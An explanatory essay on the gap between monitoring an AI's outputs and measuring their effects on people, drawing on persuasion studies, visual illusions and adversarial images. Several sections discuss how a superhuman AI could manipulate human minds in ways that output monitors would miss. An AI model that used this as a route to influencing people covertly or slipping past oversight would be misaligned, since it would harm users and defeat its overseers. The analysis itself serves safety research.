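# Seeing an AI's outputs without knowing their effect on people

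## Why an output and its effect are different things to observe

People who oversee an AI system can usually read everything it produces, but reading alone does not show how those outputs affect the people who receive them. For example, a reviewer at a company that runs a chatbot might have the complete transcript of a forty-minute conversation about a proposed tax on sugary drinks. The reviewer can check each figure, look for insults and threats, and compare every reply with the company's rules. Even if the transcript passes every check, the reviewer cannot tell whether the user came away more in favour of the tax, less in favour, or with the same opinion they would have had after reading a newspaper for forty minutes.

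An *output* is anything an AI system produces that a person can receive, such as text, an image, a ranking, a suggestion or a reward in a game. An *effect* is the difference an output makes to a person's belief, feeling or action, compared with what would have happened without it. *Output monitoring* is oversight that evaluates an AI system by inspecting its outputs.

### Who reads the outputs, and what they look for

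Automated tools do most of the reading. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Human staff may then review what these tools flag, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, such as judging whether a conversation points to imminent violence, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*.

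Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works in much the same way. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models, each monitoring live conversations for a particular kind of violation. Before a release, Claude models also grade the new model's answers, with human review as an extra check. Some harms, such as click farms, show only across many conversations. To find these, Anthropic has a model summarise single interactions and then summarise the summaries. The model is instructed to flag plainly harmful use even if it does not quite fit the list of known harms.

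All these readers check whether a text's content is of a kind that the rules forbid. That is the right check for many harms, such as working malware, which is dangerous whoever asked for it. Developers also rely on this method because of the volume of text. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Output monitoring also works before release, when a system has no users whose reactions anyone could measure, and it can stop a bad reply before it reaches anybody.

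Researchers have begun to extend the method to questions about people's wellbeing. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models on 809 behaviours, such as encouraging a user to reflect or soliciting a user's secrets. A language model played the user in 48,540 short conversations, and an LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores another's outputs) decided whether each behaviour had occurred. On a sample of conversations, the judge agreed with the majority of human experts 83.3% of the time. That is respectable, given that pairs of experts agreed in only 44% to 73% of cases on four criteria that several experts rated.

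But this kind of accuracy concerns only the transcript. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes", and that a model which passes a test of supporting users' agency has not been shown to make anyone more autonomous. No human took part in the simulated conversations, so even a perfect judge could not have measured the outputs' effect on people.

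*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes classifying a text from determining its effect on the user. An observer can classify a text as illegal without studying its effect, but finding manipulative language in a text does not show whether it changed the user's decision. Similarly, a friendly reply may or may not foster dependence. An observer can establish these effects only by measuring the user.

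### An effect is a comparison

The definition of effect contains a comparison, and a little notation makes it explicit. Let *Y* be whatever someone wants to measure, say support for the sugar tax on a scale from 0 to 100. *Y* depends on the output *o*, on the state *r* of the reader who receives it, and on the setting *s*. Write *o*₀ for what the reader would have received instead, which may be another text or nothing at all. Then

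effect = *Y*(*o*, *r*, *s*) − *Y*(*o*₀, *r*, *s*)

A transcript contains *o*. It may contain hints about *r* and *s*, but it holds neither of the two quantities that the formula subtracts.

The same words can affect people differently depending on the reader's state. "Most people your age have started a pension" may reassure a reader who has one and alarm a reader who doesn't. The setting matters too, since advice to "just pick one" has different consequences on an idle afternoon than ten minutes before a deadline. Also, *o* need not be a single message. Ibrahim and colleagues describe harms that build up over weeks of conversation in which each reply looks benign on its own. For reasons like these, *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the interaction between person and system, rather than the model by itself, as what should be evaluated.

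The user's replies in a chat transcript give some evidence of what the user thinks after the conversation. Measuring the conversation's effect also requires knowing what the same person would have thought without it, which the replies don't show. A user who types "you've convinced me" may have been drifting that way already, or may be ending the conversation politely. A user who argues to the last line may think differently a week later.

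An output's effect on any one person can't be observed directly, because nobody can both read a text and not read it. Researchers therefore use a *control group* of people whom they randomly assign not to receive the output. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, mood, prior opinion and everything else, so the control group's results show what would have happened to the others without the output.

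Suppose a thousand people read a chatbot's case for the sugar tax, and their average support rises from 50 to 60. Anyone looking at those readers alone would credit the text with 10 points. Now suppose that the control group, which read nothing about the tax, rose from 50 to 58 over the same period, perhaps because a news story about childhood diabetes broke that week. The effect of the text is

(60 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 2 points.

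The 2 would not appear in any transcript, even if we had a thousand of them. Readers would not be aware of it either, and could honestly report that they had moved by 10.

Chance can also produce a gap of 2 points. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points, then with 100 people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error, or typical chance fluctuation, of nearly 3 points. A researcher can conclude almost nothing from a 2-point gap in that case. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the same gap is clearly distinguishable from chance. Even then, an average effect of 2 points could mean that everyone moved up by 2, or that half the readers moved up by 12 and the other half down by 8.

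The choice of *o*₀ determines what an experiment measures. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief on a 0–100 scale before and after they talked with a model that argued for one side. The control group read information cards that the researchers had also slanted towards one option. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A control group that read nothing would have given a different but equally correct number.

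The choice of *Y* matters just as much. A user who goes from mildly to passionately favouring the tax would still vote the same way, so a study that records only the vote finds no effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) makes the general point that AI advice can strengthen or weaken a user's belief without changing their final decision.

### How researchers express the size of an effect

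Raw points are hard to interpret without knowing the scale, so studies often divide the effect by the standard deviation of the scores. If support for the tax has a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations, which is small. If the scores are bell-shaped, a random person who read the text will be more favourable than a random person who did not about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the text had no effect.

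For yes-or-no outcomes the plainest measure is the difference in *percentage points*. If 40% of the control group would sign a petition for the tax and 44% of the readers would, the effect is 4 percentage points. (It is also a rise of 10 per cent, since 4 is a tenth of 40, and news reports often confuse the two.)

Many papers give an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 44% corresponds to odds of 0.44/0.56, or 0.79, and 40% to odds of 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.18, where a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Odds ratios suit statistical models, but they are easy to misread because the same ratio can mean very different changes in the chance of an event. An odds ratio of 2 takes an event from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to 67%, so a reader needs the control group's rate to know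 whether the increase was about 1 percentage point or 17.

### Four ways of going wrong

An observer with the whole output in view can still misjudge its effect, and the mistakes differ in what would correct them.

An *unnoticed feature* is visible, but the observer does not notice it. For example, a shopper looks at a supermarket shelf without noticing that the most expensive brand is at eye level. In such cases, a better description of the output helps, as does a second observer who knows where to look.

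With an *unpredicted effect*, the observer sees the feature but fails to foresee what it will do. For example, a parent pays a child for every book finished, and the child starts choosing the thinnest books. The parent made the rule and knew it well, but would have learned more about its effect by watching the child than by rereading the rule.

An *effect that survives knowledge* continues after the person knows about the influence, or even how it works. For example, people know that a price of 9.99 is effectively ten, but it still feels cheaper. Such effects matter for any safeguard that relies on telling people how they are being influenced.

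The last error is the opposite one, a *wrongly assumed effect*. The observer believes that an output influences people when it doesn't, or greatly overestimates its influence. For example, a manager hangs inspiring posters in the office and credits them with a good quarter that would have happened anyway. An alarming transcript can mislead a reviewer in the same way. A control group is the natural way to check for this error.

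### Could a good enough observer read the effect off the output?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, gave a general argument for doubting that even an expert observer could look at an output and work out its effect. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A novice facing a strong chess program is in this position on the board, but can still be confident that the program will not reach out and knock the pieces over.

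Ordinary uncontainability of this kind is no great obstacle to output monitoring, because the monitor only has to judge a move when it arrives, not think of it in advance. Yudkowsky's stronger version, *strong cognitive uncontainability*, is more troublesome. The agent uses facts that the observer lacks, so the observer would not recognise a winning strategy even after seeing the full design. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might never think of running cold river water over the surfaces near the rooms, but would see why it could work if someone suggested it. If the same person were given a drawing of an air conditioner, they could study every pipe and still have no reason to expect cold air, because they wouldn't know how pressure, evaporation and temperature are related. The machine works by compressing a fluid, which heats up and sheds that heat outdoors, then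 turns cold as it expands inside.

Yudkowsky notes that a system less capable overall than a human can still surprise people if it searches among possibilities that humans handle badly.

How far this applies to outputs that people read depends on how rich a domain the human mind is. *Rich domain*, another page from the same body of writing, calls a domain rich if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to search, and if people don't know enough about its workings to rule outcomes out with confidence. The page places noughts and crosses, as pure logic, at one end of a spectrum and the human brain far along it, just before the Internet and the real world. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on Arbital, the explanatory website that first carried these pages, lists human psychology as a rich domain. It also warns that under strong uncontainability people may be unable to set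 a low limit on how well an AI could do.

Yudkowsky made the point more strongly in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that people understand human thought poorly and that it shows odd phenomena such as hypnosis, mania and optical illusions. An opponent with superhuman abilities could therefore win by influencing people's minds, using methods that someone could watch step by step and still not understand why they worked. Optical illusions give the argument some support, because vision scientists have used their growing knowledge of the eye and brain to design new ones, as the book supplement *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions* describes.

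However, people understand some domains well enough to bound what any agent can do in them. No chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary, non-radioactive reagents, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave atomic nuclei unchanged. People can be sure of this without imagining every possible recipe. Similarly, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat someone who knows the basic strategy. If psychology were like chemistry in this way, a reviewer could clear a transcript without having thought of every trick it might contain.

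Psychology has no law of that strength about persuasion, and the arguments people offer instead are indirect. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. Because persuading others has long affected reproductive success, human minds may already be much nearer the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics. The essay also acknowledges that language models already persuade fairly well, which counts against the guess. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that prisoners mostly do not talk their way out of prison, despite having strong motives and plenty of time. Both observations are some evidence about the kinds of persuaders humanity has met so far, but they don't cover a system that can try out millions of variants on millions of people and keep whatever works.

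The air conditioner analogy also has a weakness. It shows that an unknown mechanism can have a large effect, but not how many such mechanisms the mind contains or how strong they are. People could know little about why a message works and still be right that no message of its length has a large effect on anyone.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide what sort of domain psychology is. Researchers can ask experts to predict the effects of a set of outputs and then run the trial. Accurate forecasts would be a real sign that experts can work out effects from the outputs themselves if a machine had tuned those outputs against people's measured responses, but would prove little if the outputs were familiar leaflets and speeches. If a result surprises the experts, it matters whether existing theory explains it at once or someone has to discover a new mechanism. If effects level off as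 the systems producing them grow stronger, that is some evidence of a limit, but it is weaker than the evidence available in chemistry because it covers only the searches that somebody has run. The answer may also vary within psychology, since experts may be able to predict the effects of five minutes of text about a sugar tax but not those of a year of daily conversation with an AI companion.

The eleventh-century householder could also switch the machine on and hold a hand in front of it, which requires no theory of heat. Similarly, a controlled experiment can show an output's effect on people even when nobody understands how the output works, provided that someone thinks to run it and any harm from the trial would be tolerable.

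### Hidden influence and manipulation

Discussions of AI influence tend to confuse effects that nobody sees with effects that are wrong. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. *Rational persuasion* works through reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up when the person thinks them over. A chatbot that argues for a sugar tax by presenting studies on sugar and diabetes is attempting rational persuasion. If it tells a hesitant user that decent parents support the tax, it is attempting manipulation.

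Definitions of manipulation differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that experts often define it by the target's lack of full awareness. Akbulut and colleagues focus instead on whether it circumvents the target's reasoning, including by exploiting mental biases or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as "often" covert. That qualifier seems right, because the remark about decent parents is made openly, and the user may recognise it as a guilt trip, resent it, and still give in.

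An effect can be hidden without being manipulative or harmful. Suppose a hospital's AI system rewrites a leaflet in shorter sentences, and more patients take their tablets on time. The patients never noticed the sentence length, and a reviewer comparing the two leaflets might not have predicted the improvement. Only a control group would reveal that the rewrite caused it. The shorter sentences helped patients understand the leaflet and didn't bypass anyone's judgement.

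Akbulut and colleagues separate *process harm*, the wrong done by trying to subvert someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which occurs if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. A failed guilt trip involves process harm but not outcome harm. Monitoring outputs may catch the attempt, but finding the outcome requires measuring its effect on people, and even that doesn't show how they were influenced. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative" because honest and manipulative arguments could both have contributed to it. The distinction also matters in EU law. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator with only a transcript has evidence about the technique but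 still has to find out about the harm.

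## Visual illusions that persist after they are explained

Illusions in pictures are the simplest examples of an effect that persists after people understand it. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so an inspector can know the output completely. A viewer who learns how an illusion works while looking at it will usually still see it.

### Two squares of the same grey

Edward Adelson (1995), a vision scientist at MIT, drew a chequered floor with a cylinder standing on it and casting a shadow. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a light square inside the shadow. B looks much lighter than A, but their pixel values are identical. In Michael Bach's version, *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, the viewer can hide everything except the two squares, which then look equal.

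The illusion arises because vision has to separate the colour of a surface from the light falling on it. The online chapter *Seeing* gives the relation in simplified form as

*I* = *E* × *R*

where *I* is the intensity in the image, *E* is the illumination and *R* is the fraction of light that the surface reflects. Suppose that A reflects 30% of the light and stands in illumination of 100 units, while B reflects 60% but gets only 50 units because of the shadow. Both then send 30 units to the eye. The eye receives *I*, but what helps a person to recognise objects is *R*, which stays the same when a cloud passes. Adelson, in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions*, calls the task of recovering it "lightness constancy".

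One equation with two unknowns has no unique solution, so the visual system relies on cues, several of which are described by Adelson's laboratory, the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT. B is lighter than the squares next to it, which usually means that a surface is pale. The edge of the shadow is soft, and vision tends to ignore gradual changes in light. The squares also meet in X-shaped corners, which usually mark a change of paint rather than lighting. These cues all suggest, correctly, that B is a pale square in shadow. The laboratory therefore considers the illusion a success of the visual system, which did not evolve to measure light levels.

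*The Checker Shadow “Illusion”* (2018), a philosophical paper, argues that the usual presentations of the figure misinterpret it. The question of whether A and B are the same colour is ambiguous, because the patches of ink match but the squares on the depicted floor do not. But the effect remains when the question is plainly about the ink. A viewer who measures the pixels will confidently change their answer, but B will still look lighter than A.

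An inspector who had only the pixel values would know that the two squares are the same shade, because their values are equal. But the inspector would need a theory of how people see shadows, or a person to ask, to find out how the squares look.

The Müller-Lyer illusion works similarly with length. Two lines are equally long, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed ones. The second line looks longer, even to someone holding a ruler against it. The illusion is stronger in some cultures than in others. A commenter on the forum post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* suggests that people who grow up with few straight lines around them have less reason to learn the assumption behind it. If that's right, the effect of even a simple drawing depends on the viewer's history.

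### Can belief change what people see?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the persistence of illusions as evidence that perception is *modular*, meaning that it processes input without access to most of what the person knows. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn claimed more narrowly that the early stages of vision are cognitively impenetrable.

Many psychologists came to reject this view. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of thought, desire or emotion on what people see. Some reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, or that a room looks darker to people who have just recalled doing something unethical. Firestone and Scholl argued that none of the studies provides compelling evidence of such effects, and traced the results to six recurring mistakes.

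One of their tests is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. An eye defect that stretched the world he saw could not explain this, as people once supposed, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too. The two distortions would have cancelled out, and the painted figures would have had normal proportions. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to the dark room by replacing the original study's numerical brightness ratings with patches of grey. If recalling an unethical act really darkened participants' vision, it should have darkened the patches too, and the effect should have vanished. Participants still chose a darker patch after recalling an unethical act, so the effect was not a change in how the room looked.

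This is strong evidence about that study, and a reason for caution when measuring effects by asking people what they experienced, since their reports can change while the experience stays the same. It's weaker evidence about the other papers. Firestone and Scholl tested several prominent cases directly and argued that the same mistakes could explain the rest. Their article drew many replies, including *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017), whose co-authors include the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

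The dispute matters less for the checker-shadow illusion than it may seem. Everyone accepts that vision uses assumptions about the world, such as that shadows have soft edges. They disagree about whether people's current beliefs and wishes can also alter what they see. Even if some can, believing that A and B are the same grey doesn't make them look the same.

Knowledge can still help because people can use it to change what reaches their eyes, though Firestone and Scholl set this aside as trivial for their purposes. Someone who knows about the illusion can cover the surrounding squares. A warning may therefore be useful if it prompts people to check or look away, even though it doesn't change the effect.

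### An illusion without an agreed explanation

The psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka published *Rotating Snakes* in 2003, a still image of coiled discs that seem to turn, especially when the viewer's eyes move around the page. Kitaoka had strengthened a kind of illusion that researchers had known about since 1979. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues write in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* that no explanation for it has yet gained consensus.

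Eye movements are clearly involved. Science News' *Snakes swirl in blink (and jump) of an eye* describes an experiment in which eight volunteers held down a button whenever the snakes appeared to move. They blinked more and made more microsaccades (tiny jumps of the eye) just before the motion began. This doesn't explain why a jump in any direction should produce rotation in one particular direction. Some researchers attribute this to differences in how quickly nerve cells respond to light and dark areas. *A new explanation of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion* argues that these differences can't explain how long the motion lasts in the 1979 version, and proposes that blinks and changes in pupil size cause the motion by altering the light reaching the retina.

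The simplest account comes from Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*. The discs repeat a cycle of four shades, for instance black (0), very dark grey (0.05), white (1) and mid-grey (0.5). Suppose that this pattern suddenly replaces a uniform grey of 0.5. In the model, a motion detector sits across each pair of neighbouring stripes, and its signal is half the difference between them. The four signals are

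−0.025, −0.475, +0.25 and +0.25

where the sign gives the direction of motion. They add up to zero, as they must, because the differences around a closed cycle always cancel. No motion should appear.

Real nerve cells, however, tend to saturate, so doubling a strong input less than doubles the response. A square root is a simple way to imitate this. Taking the root of each signal and keeping its sign gives about −0.16, −0.69, +0.5 and +0.5, which add up to +0.15. Saturation has reduced the large signal more than the medium ones, leaving a false motion signal. If the two greys are 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the signals cancel even after saturation.

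The model also predicts that certain shades will reverse the rotation, and people do see this. But it predicts that the reversed motion will be as strong as the normal one, when it is much weaker. On the companion page *“Rotating Snakes” with luminance control*, Bach suggests that evolution never corrected the fault because such sequences of grey rarely occur in nature.

The arithmetic is easy once someone has proposed the detectors and the saturation. But people learned of the effect by looking at the picture, and more than twenty years later they still disagree about its cause.

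### Searching for illusions with neural networks

In an early attempt to automate the search, Williams and Yampolskiy collected over 6,000 pictures of illusions and trained a network to produce more. After seven hours of training it had created "nothing of value", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Optical illusions and why neural networks can't seem to figure them out* (2018). The network had no information about how the illusions affect a viewer.

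Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, used a neural network in place of a human viewer to generate illusions. The network, PredNet, was trained to predict the next frame of ordinary video from a camera worn around an amusement park. Watanabe's group had already found that it predicted rotation when shown the snakes. Sinapayen and Watanabe used a second program to generate patterns of concentric rings, and showed each pattern to PredNet as twenty identical frames. The correct prediction was another identical frame, so they counted any predicted movement as illusory. The program then mutated the best patterns and repeated the process.

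The size of the predicted movement alone was a poor guide, because PredNet predicted motion in some images where neither the researchers nor the people they asked saw any. By trial and error, the researchers arrived at a score that gave 70% of the weight to how well the predicted movements lined up and 30% to their strength. They acknowledge that they can't justify most of the score's components.

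In March 2025, 293 people rated the movement they saw in ten images, and each person's ratings were scaled so that their highest became 1. *Rotating Snakes* had a median of 1, and a version of the 1979 illusion had 0.25. The machine's greyscale rotating images fell between the two, so the system had found patterns that work on people. Its colour images had also passed the machine's threshold, but their median was 0, so the stand-in poorly predicted what most people would see in them. About a third of participants did see some movement in the colour images.

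Other networks have been unreliable stand-ins too. Rosario (2025) notes that PredNet's response to the snakes is not robust across copies of the network, and *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023) reports a similar problem. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that estimate motion. Only one, whose design borrows from human vision, produced roughly the right rotation, and only when the researchers shifted the image to imitate eye movements. On red and green versions, it often predicted the wrong direction. Newer general-purpose models may do better. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) found a human-like bias in models that handle both images and text.

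Human designers have no reliable theory to work from either. Sinapayen and Watanabe write that people typically create motion illusions "by trial and error". Sinapayen told Communications of the ACM's *Fooling You, Fooling Me* that a designer tries an idea and adjusts the image by hand until satisfied. Unlike PredNet, the designer has a human visual system to test each version on. In the same article, Alexandra Gomez-Villa, who generates colour and brightness illusions with AI, says the hard part is discovering a new phenomenon. AI systems had mostly produced new examples of known types.

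### Predicting colours that people had never seen

Sometimes a theory predicts an experience before people have it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, collects examples. In the most striking one, *Chimerical Colors*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (2007) used a model of colour vision by Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson to predict sensations "that normal people have almost certainly never had before".

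The eye has three kinds of cone cell, which respond mainly to short, medium and long wavelengths. Call their activity *S*, *M* and *L*, and the brightness of the surroundings *B*, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The model combines them into three signals, which Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland’s Novel Strategy*, sets out as follows:

green/red = 50 + (*L* − *M*)/2

blue/yellow = 50 + (*L* + *M*)/4 − *S*/2

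white/black = 50 + (*L* + *M* + *S*)/6 − *B*/2

A colour sensation corresponds to three values, and 50 on either of the first two scales means no hue in that direction. Because all three signals depend on the same cones, some combinations can't normally occur. For the deepest black, the third signal must be 0, which requires *B* = 100 and no cone activity. The first two signals are then 50, so ordinary vision never produces a colour that is as dark as black and also blue.

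Fatigue makes it possible, because staring at strong yellow tires the blue/yellow cells and their signal then falls below its usual value, say by 30 points. If the viewer now looks at a black patch, the three signals are 50, 20 and 0. According to the model, the patch should look blue but still be as dark as black. Churchland supplied colour plates so that readers could try such combinations themselves.

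Havrilla objects that such success doesn't prove that the model correctly explains colour experience, since a rival theory might predict the same sensations. This objection matters less for the question of influence than for Churchland's philosophical aim of identifying sensations with patterns of nerve activity, because a procedure that produces a new sensation works whichever theory is correct.

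The supplement's other examples include a picture of a black hole that appears to expand. Viewers' pupils widened as if they were about to enter a dark place, so the image affected an involuntary response as well as what people said. Laeng, Canoluk and Nabil (2025), in *Pupil adjustments to illusory perceptions of the light intensity of object surfaces*, found that pupils also respond to illusory differences in brightness between equally bright surfaces. In another of the supplement's examples, an image becomes practically invisible if it flashes at a low point in a rhythm of the viewer's brain activity, although a recording of the screen would be the same whether or not the viewer saw the image.

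### From illusions to a mind that understands ours

The supplement explicitly concludes only that a richer understanding of biology gives "a greater range of strategic motion". Its context suggests a larger conclusion, since it accompanies a chapter called "We'd Lose", and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 6* describes trying to counter or contain superintelligent AI as "a dicey affair". The implied argument is that if modest progress in vision science let people produce sensations that nobody had imagined, a mind that understood ours far better than we do could go much further, which would make illusions evidence for strong cognitive uncontainability.

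Churchland's colours support the first step, from understanding a mechanism to producing new effects. The snakes suggest that understanding isn't necessary, since trial and error on a human viewer produced a stronger illusion than any theory had. But both cases concern vision, and extending them to belief and choice is a much larger step.

Fodor's own theory gives a reason for caution. He thought that people draw on their knowledge when forming beliefs, but that perception has no access to most of it. On this view, illusions persist because they arise in a part of the mind that evidence can't correct. The viewer of the checker-shadow still ends up with a true belief about the squares, so the illusion doesn't produce the false belief a manipulator would need. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that people often act on appearances without checking them, but showing whether they do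 so in a given choice would require studying choices.

Illusions are also unusually easy to expose. A ruler or a light meter gives the same reading whatever the viewer sees, and the viewer can use it within seconds. No similar tool can measure how far a conversation has distorted someone's opinion. Illusions are also mostly harmless, so people have good reason to publish and share them. An influence that benefited its designer would not get the same publicity, so famous illusions are a poor sample of the influences that are possible.

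*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of intelligence, argues that no agent could predict a human brain beyond a certain accuracy. Such a limit would make it harder to steer one person through a long series of decisions. It would matter less for an illusion-like trick, because the designer only needs to know that most people respond to one stimulus in the same way.

A more serious limit is that illusions cause only a narrow range of errors. They change how light, long or colourful something looks, or whether it seems to move. A designer can't draw a pattern that instils any false belief they choose, such as that a particular bank is about to fail. A commenter on *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* contrasts this with image classifiers, where an attacker can compute a slight change to a picture that produces almost any wrong answer they want.

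## Images and reward schedules computed to steer people

An *adversarial example* is an input altered by computation to fool a classifier. Since 2018 several groups have tested whether altered images can also mislead people, and others have used a similar method to compute the order of rewards in simple games. These experiments come closer than illusions do to steering someone towards a result chosen in advance.

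Researchers first build or borrow a model that predicts how people will respond to an input. A search program then tries inputs on the model and adjusts them until the model produces the response the researchers want. Finally, the researchers give the resulting inputs to people and measure what they do. The search runs on a model because it can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than any volunteer would complete. Sinapayen and Watanabe's search for motion illusions followed these steps, with PredNet as the model. Training a chatbot on its users' approval is the same kind of search, except that people's own reactions guide it.

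### How to make an adversarial image

An image classifier turns the numbers in an image into a probability for each category, such as 95% for "bear" and almost nothing for "truck". Raising the red value of one pixel changes these probabilities very slightly. Anyone who has the classifier's internal settings can calculate, for all the numbers in the image at once, whether raising or lowering each would make "truck" more probable. They change every number a little in that direction, recalculate and repeat. If a number moves further from its original value than a fixed limit allows, they set it back to that limit.

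Researchers often state this limit on the 0 to 255 scale that digital images use for the red, green and blue in each pixel. With a limit of 2, a value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. With a limit of 32, it can become anything from 88 to 152, and viewers can notice changes of that size.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.0001 or −0.0001, adds up the results, and answers "truck" if the total is high enough. An image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. If each one moves by 2 in the direction its weight favours, the total rises by

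196,608 × 2 × 0.0001 ≈ 39.

If the same changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by less than 0.1. An inspector who measured only how much the image changed couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Researchers can't run this calculation on a person because they don't know the brain's internal settings. They rely instead on *transfer*. An image computed to fool one network often fools others with different designs, so it might also affect people.

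### Images shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes to images that were meant to fool ten neural networks at once. They put a filter in front of each network to blur the outer parts of a picture roughly as the eye does. They let each pixel value change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Then 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and pressed a button to report, for example, whether it showed a cat or a dog.

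To test whether people made more mistakes on the altered images only because the alterations had spoiled the picture, the researchers also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its strength and texture but broke its match with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the originals succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the originals than with the flipped versions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of people, and puts the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

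In another condition, neither answer choice was right. People might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog", this time with a limit of 40, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They picked the targeted animal more than half the time, which a general loss of image quality couldn't explain.

The brief exposure made small effects measurable because people who barely see a picture are easily swayed. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that participants were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered images. Elsayed and colleagues note that people generally still gave the right answer when they had no time limit, so their experiment shows an influence on people who were already unsure.

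### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out what an adversarial image will do to a network. They showed 200 people 48 strange patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". For each pattern, people chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the rest of the set. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

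People also agreed with the network in harder versions of the task. When they saw all 48 labels and were asked "What is this?", 90% of them matched the network more often than chance. Another version used handwritten digits that a network misread after some pixels were altered. People had to identify the network's wrong answer, and 89% of them did better than chance.

However, Wichmann and Geirhos point out that guessing a network's mistake is very different from making it. Somebody who correctly guesses "bagel" doesn't believe there is a bagel on the screen. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, labels and other details of the design,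 agreement fell almost to chance. An inspector looking at a real image has no list of what an attacker might have wanted people to see, which is a serious limitation.

### Choosing the more cat-like picture

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. In one experiment, 389 people looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people were asked to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Their answers to the same pair changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less damaged picture.

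With a perturbation limit of 2, people chose the version favoured by the perturbation 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger perturbations, up to a limit of 16, had larger effects on people. Across all the sizes tested, people chose the favoured version at an average rate 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

These results do not show that anyone saw a cat. In a separate test, people classifying single altered images made relatively few mistakes, even at a limit of 16. Participants comparing the pairs typically felt that their choices were arbitrary, according to two of the researchers in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

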